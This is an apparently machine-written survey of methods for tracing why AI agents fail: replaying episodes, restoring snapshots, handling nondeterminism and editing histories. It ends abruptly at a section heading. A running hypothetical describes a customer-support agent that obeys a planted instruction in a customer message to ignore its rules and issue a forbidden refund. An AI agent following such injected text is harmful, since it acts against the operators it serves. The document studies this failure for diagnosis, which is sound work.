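# Causal intervention methods for long AI agent episodes and tool use

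## What it means to intervene on an agent's episode

Causal intervention on agent episodes is a group of methods for finding out why an AI agent did what it did. An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, calls a tool and reads the result. One complete run on a task is an episode, and the recorded sequence of actions and results is its trajectory. When an agent fails a task or does something its users didn't want, the trajectory may run to hundreds of steps with no sign of which one was responsible. To find the cause, researchers restore an earlier state of the episode, change one thing, let the agent continue to the end, and compare the outcomes.

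### Language models and the agent loop

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and maps each token to a long vector of numbers. A stack of layers refines these vectors. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a browser tool that introduces non-experts to the inner workings of language models, calls the vector at one layer and one token position an activation. After the last layer, a final calculation turns the result into a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. One run through the layers, called a forward pass, yields one new token. To get the next, the software appends that token to the text and runs the model again.

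The software samples each token, meaning it draws one at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws a token other than the most probable one. Above temperature zero, the same prompt can produce different replies.

An agent consists of a model and a program that calls it in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent. The program assembles a prompt from instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this shell command and report the output". The program executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final message. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool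 calls.

In Codex, each new prompt contains the previous one as an exact prefix, so cutting the log at a given step recovers the text the model received at that step. This doesn't hold when a conversation outgrows the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once, and Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute. The text is also only part of the episode's state. Bolin points out that tool calls can modify the local environment, and that a software agent's main product is often the code on the user's machine rather than the closing message.

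### Intervening inside one forward pass

Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks compute their outputs, already have a well-developed practice of changing one thing and observing the result, but they usually apply it to something much smaller than an episode. Lincroft and colleagues explain the main technique, activation patching, with two prompts and three forward passes. The source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", leads the model to predict "Paris". The target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", leads it to predict "Rome". In the third pass, the researcher reruns the target prompt but overwrites the activation at one layer and position with the activation from the source run. If the model now predicts "Paris", that activation was sufficient, in this context, to produce the source behaviour. If it still predicts "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else.

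*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, lists what such an experiment needs: a clean input, a corrupted input, a site inside the network and a number that measures the behaviour. A common score is the share of the lost behaviour that the patch brings back,

(m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted),

which is 0 when the patch does nothing and 1 when it restores the clean result in full. Ablation is the companion technique. The researcher removes an activation instead of transplanting one, and checks whether the behaviour disappears. "Removing" needs some care, since a network has no blank value to put in the gap. Researchers variously insert zeros, an average, or an activation from some other input, and *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that this choice, often left implicit, affects the result.

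Both techniques leave the prompt, the model's weights, and everything computed before the edited site unchanged, so the edit affects only the layers after that site.

### The episode as a structural causal model

Applying this reasoning to an episode requires a description of what depends on what, which a structural causal model provides. Such a model is a set of variables with one equation for each variable that depends on others. In the gas grill example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), the flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if pressed, 0 if not), and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame and on whether anyone put meat on the grill. Intervening on the flame means replacing its equation with "flame = low" and leaving every other equation unchanged. The meat then comes out rare, but the gas knob stays where it was, because changing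 a variable this way affects what depends on it and not its causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this operation as do(flame = low), and the "do" notation is now standard.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, a tool for tracing agent failures, writes an episode in these terms as

τ = [s_0, (a_1, o_1), (a_2, o_2), …, (a_n, o_n), y].

The state s_k is the agent's exact input at step k, which consists of the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the full message history. The action a_k is sampled from the policy π(·|s_k), which is the language model with its sampling settings. The observation o_k is what the tool returns. The outcome y is a score between 0 and 1 that the investigator defines, for instance 1 if the agent leaked a password and 0 otherwise.

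The policy is a probability distribution and not an equation, but separating out the chance turns it into one. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, did this for small game-playing agents by making the random seed an explicit input. Adapted to a tool-using agent, with w_k for the state of the outside world (files, databases, running programs), the equations are:

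- action: a_k = A(s_k, u_k), where u_k is the random draw made in sampling;
- observation: o_k = O(w_k, a_k, v_k), where v_k is whatever chance enters from outside, such as network delays;
- next state of the agent: s_k with a_k and o_k appended;
- next state of the world: W(w_k, a_k, v_k);
- outcome: y = Y(τ).

The operation do(a_j = a′) replaces the first equation at step j with the chosen action a′. A trajectory's probability is the product, over all steps, of π(a_k|s_k) and P(o_k|s_k, a_k). The intervention removes the factor π(a_j|s_j) and keeps all the others. Everything before step j stays the same, and everything after it must be rerun.

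### Reading a transcript and intervening on it

Reading an agent's log is not enough to establish what caused an outcome, because two things can occur together without one causing the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Cheryl, whose occasional potassium deficiency makes her likely both to eat a banana and to get a migraine. In the example, her chance of a migraine on a day when she happens to eat a banana is about 65%. If someone makes her eat one, the chance is 26%, the same as if someone stopped her from eating one. Similarly, suppose a support agent's episodes end in complaints more often when it looks up an order twice. Confusing messages may well cause both the second lookup and the complaint, in which case a rule against double lookups would not reduce complaints.

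Déletang and colleagues at DeepMind showed the effect directly in agents, before tool-using language models were common. They put two agents, A and B, in a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at one end. In the test mazes, the type of floor, grass or sand, always matched the side the pill was on. When the pill was on the left, both agents went left in 99.6% of runs, so they looked equally competent from the record alone. The researchers then set the pill's position independently of the floor. Agent B still went to the left-hand pill 99.6% of the time, but Agent A did so only 53.6% of the time, little better than chance, because it had been following the floor. The researchers' simulator could rewind a run, change its random seed or start a new branch from the middle. Investigators of language-model agents now try to do roughly the same in much less controlled environments. The right variable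 to change was easy to find in the maze because the floor was in plain view. The researchers acknowledged that this would not hold in general, and that coming up with the right hypotheses was the laborious part.

Language models have a poor record of finding the responsible step by reading failed transcripts. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents, in a dataset called Who&When, and had three experts mark the step at fault in each. The best automated method picked the same step 14.2% of the time. The experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their annotations, and nobody reran the episodes to check the labels. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted coding agents from points along their own failed runs and measured how often they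 went on to succeed. Four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, had marked the first mistake in each run. For one agent, the chance of success did not fall at 64 of the 95 marked steps tested.

### A refund, and the decisive step

Shah gives a small example in which a customer-support agent receives a message containing a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent checks the order in the database, decides to issue the refund, calls the refund tool, and sends the customer a polite closing message. Let y be 1 if the customer gets money that the rules forbid.

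As a hypothetical example, suppose the agent decides to refund in 60% of draws given this message. After writing down that decision, it calls the refund tool 99% of the time. Without the decision, it never calls the tool. An investigator returns to each step in turn, resamples it, and runs the episode to the end.

| Step | What the agent did | Chance of a wrongful refund after taking the step again |
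|---|---|---|
| 1 | looked up the order | 59% |
| 2 | decided to refund | 59% |
| 3 | issued the refund | 99% |
| 4 | wrote the confirmation | 100% |

The agent issues the refund at step 3, but rerunning step 3 changes almost nothing, because the decision to refund is already in the history and the agent carries it out. The episode could have gone differently at step 2. Restarting from step 1, a harmless order lookup, lowers the refund rate as much as restarting from step 2. This is because the agent also takes step 2 again, which accounts for the whole difference.

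An investigator can also intervene on the planted sentence itself. An agent that issues a refund because of an instruction in a stranger's message may leave a very similar transcript to one that does so because it misread the returns policy. Deleting the sentence while keeping the rest of the message distinguishes the two explanations. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating an AI system's harmful acts, makes the point that many motives are compatible with the same behaviour, so a bad action does not by itself reveal its cause.

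Zhang and colleagues formally defined the step responsible for a failure. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the episode failed and 0 if it succeeded. For a mistaken action a_t, let τ^(t) be the trajectory that results from replacing a_t with a correct action and leaving the earlier steps unchanged. The error is decisive if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(t)) = 0. If several errors pass this test, the earliest is the decisive step. In the refund episode, either correcting step 2 or blocking the call at step 3 prevents the harm, so step 2 is decisive. Passing the message to a human at step 1 would also have prevented the harm, but the lookup the agent made there was not a mistake, so step 1 does not count. The result therefore depends heavily on which steps were already judged to be mistakes.

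The definition also leaves room for disagreement about what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues have the later actions "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness", which assumes that the agent makes no further errors. *ReCast* (2026), a method for ranking the steps of a failed run by responsibility, instead re-executes the episode from the corrected step and checks how it ends. Blocking the refund call fixes the episode under Zhang and colleagues' assumption, but it may not when the episode is re-executed, because the agent still has its decision on record and can call the tool again a step later.

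Related terms are easy to confuse with this one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) records the origin step, the earliest point at which the state went wrong in a way that led to the failure, whether or not a correction there would have saved the run. Shen and colleagues use "decisive step" for the step with the largest drop in the agent's probability of success. By that measure, real coding agents behave rather like the refund agent. In 35 of 47 failed runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, the largest drop came at or before the agent's first edit to the code. Only 6% of the decisive steps were edits, while 81% were steps in which the agent read something, though reading made up 75% of all steps. The method seldom identifies the exact step where the drop occurred, but the early timing is consistent with the agent adopting a wrong idea while exploring and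 writing it into the code later.

### From a forward pass to an episode

Intervening on an episode differs from intervening on a single forward pass in four ways: the agent makes new decisions at later steps, the environment has its own state, the agent may undo the edit, and each rerun is one sample from a distribution.

After an edit to one step of an episode, the agent may call different tools, open different files, and finish in half or twice as many steps, so the rest of the original log no longer describes what it would do. Patching a forward pass also changes the computation in later layers, but the number of layers and the operations they perform stay fixed. *CausalFlow* (2026), a method for repairing failed runs, models each step as dependent on all previous steps, so intervening on one requires re-executing all later steps.

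An agent's episode can change systems outside the model, such as databases and files, so rerunning it from an earlier step requires restoring those systems too. Activation patching avoids this problem because the entire system is in the computer's memory. In the refund case, if the investigator rewinds the conversation but not the payment database, the second lookup may report that the customer already has the money, and the agent will base its decision on different facts. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists the message history and file system snapshots as the minimum for rerunning an incident, and cautions that live external services may still make a full reconstruction impossible.

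An agent can also detect a disturbance and correct for it. Déletang and colleagues ran a second maze in which a cue at the entrance showed which way to turn at the far end. Midway, they pushed the agent to the opposite wall. An agent with internal memory walked back and reached the correct end in 99.6% of runs. An agent without memory, which had been using the wall as its reminder, reached it in 10.7% of runs with one cue and 0.4% with the other. The push changed the first agent's route but not its outcome. A null result after an edit can therefore mean that the edited step was irrelevant, or that it mattered and the agent corrected for the edit. A milder form of this occurs in forward passes. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) discusses "backup" components in the language model GPT-2 that have little measurable effect until researchers knock out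 the components that normally do the job, at which point the backups take over.

Finally, every step involves chance. Even at temperature zero, Shah notes, hosted models vary from run to run because of floating-point rounding and the way servers batch requests. Shen and colleagues had one agent, at temperature 0.7, attempt each of 150 programming tasks eight times with nothing changed between attempts. It succeeded every time on 77 tasks, never on 28, and only some of the time on the other 45. Zhang and colleagues' definition treats success after a correction as a yes-or-no fact. For tasks like those 45, it has to compare the probability of success after the correction, P(y | do(a_j = a′)), with the probability without it. An agent that solves a task 40% of the time will also solve it 40% of the time after an edit that has no effect, so one successful rerun is weak evidence that the edit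 mattered.

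## Recording an episode and restoring an earlier state

To rerun the refund episode from step 2, an investigator has to restore the agent's environment as well as the conversation. Shortening the conversation doesn't undo commands such as `rm`, which deletes files, or `pip install`, which installs software. Both examples come from *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that saves and restores the machines agents work on.

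Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, use the term "executable state" for what an investigator must restore besides the conversation. It consists of the environment, such as files and databases, and the running processes, with their open files and random number streams. An investigator has four options: restore the state by re-executing the recorded actions or loading a snapshot, or do without it by answering tool calls from the recording or having a language model imitate the tools.

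### Re-executing the recorded actions

The simplest method is to start a fresh environment and rerun the agent's recorded actions in order up to step k, without calling the model. This needs only the log and the original starting point. If every tool behaves the same way each time, the replay rebuilds files, databases and running programs together, including parts of the state that nobody saved.

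Tools that depend on the outside world often behave differently when run again. A package server may have published a newer version since the original run, or a web page may have changed. The rebuilt environment then no longer matches the history in the agent's prompt. Comparing each new tool result with the recorded one catches many of these differences, but it misses changes to a file whose contents no tool displayed.

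Re-execution also performs the agent's actions again. Rerunning the refund episode up to step 4, the closing message, would issue the refund a second time. The method therefore suits sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running an agent's commands, and mocked tools, which imitate a service without its effects. Shah demonstrates Causal Agent Replay only on mocked tools and leaves real tools with side effects out of scope.

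It is also slow. On coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Dong and colleagues needed an average of 14.2 seconds to return to an earlier step this way. About half of that time went to re-executing actions, and most of the rest to restarting the agent and reloading its indexes. The re-execution time grows with the number of steps to repeat.

Investigators don't always check whether re-execution reached the right state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a study in which Min and colleagues rebuilt the state of AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps, at 590 points in agents' episodes. Min and colleagues chose re-execution because AppWorld's own save function did not faithfully restore the state of its server. To confirm that two rebuilt states matched, they compared hashes, which are short codes computed from data so that equal data give equal codes. But they computed the hashes from the task and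 the list of commands, not from the resulting state. Equal hashes therefore showed that two runs had the same task and commands, but the resulting states could still have differed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found AppWorld deterministic in small tests of their own, on ten freshly started tasks and five short scripts, but nobody has compared the 590 states themselves.

### Loading a snapshot

A snapshot is a saved copy of the state at one step. Loading it returns the agent to that step without repeating earlier actions, but restores only what the copy contains. Some widely used methods save only files. Two frameworks for coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, reset the project directory with Git, a version-control tool, which loses the state of any running programs. If the agent had a debugger open at step k, that debugging session can't be recovered. If a program keeps running through the reset,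 the result may be worse, because its memory still holds the contents of files that no longer exist. Restoring memory without files leaves a program from the earlier step working with files from a later one. Dong and colleagues therefore save files and memory at the same moment, between the agent's actions.

Copying a whole machine after every action would take too long, but little changes between steps. In the coding runs Dong and colleagues examined, an average step changed 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the files. DeltaBox stores only the changes. For files, it makes the current layer of the file system read-only and puts an empty writable layer on top. Later edits go into the new layer, and DeltaBox restores the earlier state by switching back to the earlier set of layers. For memory, it keeps a frozen copy of the agent's process and duplicates that copy to resume from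 that point.

DeltaBox restored a state in 1.86 milliseconds on average, compared with 425 milliseconds for E2B and 644 for CubeSandbox, which both save entire virtual machines. Dong and colleagues built DeltaBox for search and training, where a program tries many branches from one point, but causal analysis needs to do this too. Running 20 continuations from each step of a 100-step episode takes 2,000 restorations. These would take almost eight hours at 14.2 seconds each, but take about four seconds with DeltaBox, so nearly all of the waiting is for model calls.

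DeltaBox doesn't save the operating system's kernel or files outside the task's project directory. If an agent edits a settings file elsewhere on the machine, the edit will remain after a rollback.

A restoration can also fail without raising an error. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp first restored AppWorld by copying its database files back, the copy had no effect because the program kept using databases it had already loaded into memory. They noticed only because they had hashed the restored state itself.

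### Services outside the sandbox

A snapshot of the agent's machine doesn't cover a payment provider, a mail server or another company's database. Dong and colleagues distinguish between requests that the agent can safely send again, such as a package download, and requests that change something remotely. They list three remedies for the second kind, all of which need cooperation from outside the sandbox. The service can group changes into a transaction that it can cancel, the system can hold outputs back until the run is over, or someone can take a compensating action, such as reversing a payment. Reversing a payment doesn't quite restore the earlier state, because the account now has two extra entries, and the agent may see both when it looks up the order. No compensating action exists for an email that a customer has already read.

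Restored copies also cause trouble for the services they contact. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) explains that standard internet connection protocols assume one client with one identity, which is false once two copies of a machine are running. Copies also duplicate values meant to be unique, such as request IDs. A payment service that ignores repeated IDs might therefore discard a restored agent's refund call as a duplicate of the original, and the investigator could mistake this for an effect of the edit.

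### Answering from the recording, or from a model

An investigator can avoid these problems by not running the tools. When the agent calls one, the software returns the result from the original log. This reproduces exactly what the agent read, even if the service has since changed or closed, and the replay can't send a second refund. But it doesn't restore the state of the systems the tools act on. If the agent at step 2 now decides to read the returns policy, which it never opened in the original run, the log contains no result to return. A logged result can also be out of date. If the agent looks up the order after the refund, the result should show that the customer has been paid, but the logged lookup dates from before the payment.

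A recording tends to stop matching a new run quickly. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp reran an agent on τ²-bench, a benchmark for conversational agents, 52 of 56 model calls had diverged from the original run. Recorded results are therefore most useful for rebuilding the steps before the intervention, where the agent's actions are the same by construction. Who&When Pro, a dataset of episodes with deliberately injected errors, uses them this way and aborts when a step raises an exception.

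A language model that imitates the tools can answer any call. *CausalFlow* re-executes the steps after an edit where it can, and uses a model to predict them where it can't. The model generates plausible results without restoring the earlier state, so the measured effect depends partly on the model's biases. If it tends to predict that commands succeed, most repairs will appear to work. Its results may also be inconsistent, such as a directory listing that includes a file the agent deleted three steps earlier. An investigator can at least test the model on logged calls whose real results are known.

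Most agents use a mixture of tools, so the right method can differ from one call to the next. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, proposes that developers declare in advance which of four classes each tool belongs to:

- pure tools change nothing;
- idempotent tools have the same effect whether they run once or twice;
- reversible tools have effects that someone can undo;
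- unsafe tools have effects that nobody can undo.

Replay software should block calls to unsafe tools and log each blocked call. Otherwise the results leave out every continuation in which the agent tried something drastic, and readers can't tell that any are missing.

### Why a model's answer varies at temperature zero

Two runs from a perfectly restored state can still differ, because both the model and the environment introduce randomness. Most of the model's randomness comes from sampling, but some variation remains even at temperature zero.

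*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI lab Thinking Machines in September 2025, measured this variation and traced its cause. The researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

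The variation begins with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines found that this order doesn't vary unpredictably when a model generates text, so a server given exactly the same set of requests computes exactly the same numbers. This contradicts a common explanation for varying answers, which is that the many parallel cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish in an unpredictable order and so add numbers in an unpredictable order.

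A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the set of requests changes from moment to moment. The kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes, which can slightly change the results. An agent's next token can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The difference is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can reverse their order, and the text that follows then diverges.

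Thinking Machines rewrote the kernels to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts then came out identical, but the change made the software slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the improved version, compared with 26 seconds on the standard software.

Replay can also introduce numerical differences unrelated to other users. In the original episode, the model generated text one token at a time and reused stored intermediate results for everything earlier. After a restoration, the server may process the whole history at once, and ordinary kernels can then divide the sums differently. Thinking Machines' kernels keep the order of addition the same here too, but they do not guarantee the same result on a different GPU or software version, so an exact replay requires the same hardware and software.

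Outside investigators can't choose the kernels that a hosted model uses. Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent three requests to a hosted model, byte for byte and with the same random seed (the number that determines a random number generator's sequence of draws). None of the four comparisons reproduced the original answer. On a server they ran themselves, all 34 calls and both complete episodes matched exactly. The sample is small, and the hosted service may have ignored the seed. Shah also reports that a local model replays exactly when it handles one request at a time with a fixed seed. For hosted models, Causal Agent Replay reports an action-match rate, the share of replayed actions that agree with the recording, but Shah's paper gives no figure for it.

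### A missing position in the random stream

Environments have their own randomness, which snapshots can fail to capture. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested for this in AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent fills hidden cells of a grid by calling tools. The benchmark can make tool calls fail at random, at a rate the researcher sets. Pakhomov and Nijkamp replaced the language model with a fixed program that had the right answers and retried failed calls, up to ten attempts per cell, so any difference between two runs had to come from the environment.

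They first tested their snapshots by the usual standard, with the random failures switched off. They restored each saved state five times and compared hashes of the copies, and all 144 checks passed. They also deliberately altered single fields in some snapshots, and the hashes revealed all 45 alterations.

They then chose 24 states, each either a third or two thirds of the way through a task, and switched the failures on at rates of 0.05 and 0.20. Each state had its own random seed. For each state, they let the original run finish and compared it with runs that reached the same state in other ways. The table shows how many of the 24 states led to a pattern of tool failures or a final state that differed from the original run's.

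| How the second run reached the state | Failure rate 0.05 | Failure rate 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Ran from the start with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Re-executed the recorded actions with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Loaded a snapshot, with the same seed | 9 | 20 |
| Loaded a snapshot and the position in the random stream | 0 | 0 |

The snapshots in the third row had the same hashes as the states they came from, yet up to 20 of 24 later diverged. A random number generator turns a seed into a fixed sequence of numbers, and the benchmark uses the next number each time a tool call might fail. The snapshot did not record how much of the sequence the original run had already used, so the restored process started again from the first number. Its tool calls failed at different points from those in the original run, and the failures mismatched about as often as they would have with unrelated random numbers.

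Five copies of the same snapshot matched one another in all 24 states because they all started from the same wrong position in the number sequence. A researcher who compared only restored copies would have concluded that the replay was exact. Comparing them with a run that had never been restored revealed the error, and saving the position with the snapshot fixed it. Re-executing the actions did not need this fix because it uses up the same numbers on the way to step k.

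The final grade did not change in any of the 24 states under any condition, because the program retried until it succeeded and a failed call only delayed it. Checking only the grade would therefore have missed the divergence. A language model might give up on a failing tool and try another approach, which could change the grade, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not run one. Snapshots that pass this test could also still omit something that only a different test would reveal.

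*Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* (2021) warns that cloud machines started from one snapshot may all have the same random state, which makes values meant to be secret easier to guess. In causal analysis, shared random state makes samples less independent than they look. If an investigator starts 20 continuations from a snapshot that includes the position in the random stream, tool failures come from the same random sequence in all 20. This is right for an exact replay, but an estimate of how often the agent fails requires a fresh seed for each continuation.

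### Exact replay and equal distributions

The two uses require different standards of fidelity. Exact replay requires a restored run with the same random draws to match the original bit for bit. Equality of distributions allows individual runs to differ, as long as restoring the state doesn't change the probability of any outcome.

Some claims are about one particular episode, for example that this customer would not have received the money if the agent had passed the message to a human and every tool had responded as it did that day. Testing such a claim requires exact replay, because both runs must use the same random draws, a technique called common random numbers. Other claims are about probabilities, for example that resampling step 2 lowers the chance of a wrongful refund to 59%. For these, the restored run only has to follow the same distribution as the original, provided the investigator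 runs many continuations and compares them with a control. With hosted models, it may be possible to test only the second type of claim.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that researchers should publish a replay certificate with any such claim. A replay certificate is the measured rate at which restored runs agree with an unrestored reference run, with the acceptable level fixed beforehand. For exact replay, the certificate is the share of restored runs that match the reference. For distributions, it is evidence that some quantity, such as the success rate, differs between restored and unrestored runs by less than a chosen margin. If an agent succeeds about 40% of the time, estimating that difference to within five percentage points takes roughly 740 runs of each kind.

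If the edited and unedited continuations both start from the same restored copy, the comparison is fair even without a certificate, because any fault in the copy affects both. The measured effect is then a true effect in the restored state, but the investigator needs the certificate to apply it to the original episode. For example, if the restored payment database lacks an earlier refund to the same customer, the experiment correctly measures what the agent does with a customer who has never had a refund, whereas the customer in the original episode had already received one.

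Mahale adds a reporting rule that an effect doesn't count if it is smaller than the variation between replays without an intervention. Few researchers can apply this rule. Pakhomov and Nijkamp discuss several methods that already run interventions on agents, including Causal Agent Replay, but none of these methods reports a measured certificate.

### What a log must contain

Much of this depends on what the software wrote down while the agent was running. Later causal analysis needs four things above all:

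- **Message history.** The log should have the exact text of every prompt, with the system prompt and tool descriptions, and every tool result. Where software such as Codex replaces a long history with a shorter one, it should keep both versions.
- **File snapshots.** An investigator needs a saved state, including running processes, for each step worth returning to. For anything a tool read from outside the sandbox, the log should have the content and the time.
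- **Model version.** The name of the model is not enough. Numerical precision, serving software and GPU type all affect the output, as does whether the kernels are independent of batch size.
- **Random draws.** The log should contain the seeds, and the position in each random stream, for the model's sampling and for the environment.

Snapshots take up the most space, but not every step needs one. DeltaBox can skip the snapshot for a step that only reads files, then restore that state later by going back to the last full snapshot and repeating the reads. In one of Dong and colleagues' tests, 77% of steps only read files.

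Mahale suggests computing each random draw from a key made up of the episode's identifier, the step number and the rerun number, so that the software doesn't have to keep its place in a running sequence of random numbers. The draw for step 7 then stays the same even if an edit at step 3 makes the agent use more random numbers along the way. Building this in from the start takes a developer almost no extra effort, but nobody can add it to an episode that has already happened. The item on Mahale's list that takes the most resources to record is the model's full set of token probabilities at every draw. Without it, some estimates are less precise but still possible. No company has yet tried to meet the specification, so the effort and resources required are estimates.

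### Logging under the EU AI Act

European law now gives people a right to explanations of some AI-assisted decisions, but it does not yet require the logs that could support a causal explanation. Article 86 of the AI Act applies when an organisation relies on a high-risk AI system for a decision that significantly affects someone, such as refusing them credit. That person may obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*). The right applies from 2 August 2026, according to Mahale and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*.

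Article 12, which requires providers to build automatic logging into high-risk systems, was due to apply from that day too, but the European Union postponed it through an amendment adopted in July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment's preamble gives delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight as the reasons. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For sixteen months, people can therefore ask for an explanation while the Act's logging duty is not yet in force. During this time, providers must also investigate the causes of serious incidents under Article 73, which Mahale notes has applied since August 2026 too.

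Mahale reads the right as covering the system's role in the procedure and the substance of the decision, but not which internal step produced the output. The right also binds the organisation that used the system, which may know much less about how it works than the company that built it.

Logs may still not be good enough for replay after December 2027. Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. For credit scoring and the other listed uses, providers decide how much detail is appropriate. They have to keep only the logs under their control, for at least six months, compared with ten years for the technical documentation. If an agent's tools belong to several companies, it might be that no single company has logs of the whole episode. A European standard on AI logging could fill in some of the missing detail.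 A draft was open for public comment until 20 August 2026, but Mahale notes that drafts at that stage are not public documents.

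## Changing an action, a tool result or the history

Once the state is restored, an investigator has to choose what to change. Shah's Causal Agent Replay offers five operations that all rerun the episode from a chosen step but test different explanations of the failure.

### Five operations on the refund episode

| Operation | Example in the refund episode | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Resample the action | Draw step 2 again from the same model and history | Did the refund depend on chance at this step? |
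| Force an action | Make the agent pass the message to a human at step 2 | Would this particular decision have prevented the refund? |
| Force an observation | Make the order lookup return "outside the returns period" | Did the decision depend on what the database returned? |
| Edit the context | Delete the planted instruction from the customer's message | Did the instruction cause the refund? |
| Swap the model | Let a different model take over from step 2 | Would another model have issued the refund too? |

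Shah calls resampling the null intervention because it changes nothing except the random draw. An investigator can use it without guessing what the agent should have done, but it can only find causes that vary from draw to draw. If the agent issued the refund every time it read this message, resampling would have no effect at any step, even though the planted instruction caused every refund. To find the cause of a failure that happens every time, an investigator has to change something the agent read.

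Forcing an action requires choosing a specific replacement, and two sensible replacements can give different results. For example, passing the message to a human ends the episode, but asking the customer for a photograph of the product leaves the planted instruction in the agent's history, and the agent may issue the refund a step later. The replacement can also be off-policy, meaning something the model would not have written itself, and the agent may then react to this unusual entry in its history.

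A forced observation changes what the agent reads but not the system that produced the original result. If the agent looks up the order again, the database returns the original record, so the investigator has to alter every later lookup in the same way or change the database itself.

Context edits can change the system prompt, the user's messages and the agent's earlier turns, but the timing matters. Waiting until step 3 to delete the planted instruction probably won't prevent the refund, because the agent's decision is already in the history. Deleting it before step 2 tests whether the instruction led to the decision.

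The same is true of swapping the model. A new model that takes over at step 2 has to decide whether to refund, while one that takes over at step 3 finds the decision already made. If it refuses at step 2 but pays at step 3, the written decision was enough to make it pay.

### Why deleting a step is a poor test

The five operations don't include deleting a step to find out whether it mattered. One difficulty with deletion is that it doesn't specify what the agent did instead. Ablating part of a neural network raises the same problem.

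The agent may also repeat the deleted step. Without the order lookup in its history, the support agent lacks the order details and will probably look them up again. The episode then ends as before, which makes the lookup seem irrelevant even though the agent needed it.

Deleting a step can make the history incoherent, for example by leaving a tool result with no matching call or a later message that refers to a deleted plan. It also shortens the history, so any change in behaviour could come from the length instead of the missing content. Deletion doesn't undo the step's effects either. If an investigator deletes the record of a refund call after the payment has gone through, the agent may pay the customer twice.

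Deleting an item causes less trouble when the tool result is a list, because a search that returns nine passages instead of ten still looks normal to the agent.

### Removing one document from a search

*Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) uses this kind of deletion to study search agents. The agent used a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer 1,000 questions that each required facts from more than one Wikipedia article. It could search up to four times and read the top ten passages each time. For every passage the agent read, the researchers deleted only that passage and reran the episode from the search that returned it. This gave 23,322 comparisons, excluding episodes that ended after one turn. They scored each passage by how its deletion changed the accuracy of the final answer, the quality of the next search and the number of turns.

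For one question, the agent had to find which party the sixth governor of Hawaii belonged to. An early passage included the governor's name, Linda Lingle, but not her party, so it was not enough on its own to answer the question. The agent still needed that passage, because it used Lingle's name in its next query, which found the party.

Search engines usually rank passages by how well they answer the question on their own. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also measured this, by giving each passage to a separate model with no other information. The result had a rank correlation of −0.026 with the passage's value to the agent, so value in isolation barely predicted value to the agent. In 35.7% of cases, deleting a passage set the agent back even though the passage had not helped the separate model. They call these passages bridge documents.

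The 35.7% is weaker evidence than it looks, because passages helped the separate model in only 3.3% of cases, so almost any passage that mattered to the agent counts as a bridge document. The researchers calculate that two unrelated measures would have produced 35.6%. When they replaced the separate model with standard search-ranking scores and kept only the cases where two scores agreed, the share was 27.2%.

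It is also unclear how many of these passages the agent needed. On average, deleting a passage left the combined score almost unchanged, and the final answers became very slightly more accurate. Any small change to a prompt can lead the agent to act differently, for better or worse. The researchers set the temperature to zero but did not report any reruns with nothing deleted, which would have shown how much the score varies anyway.

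### Four kinds of edit to the history

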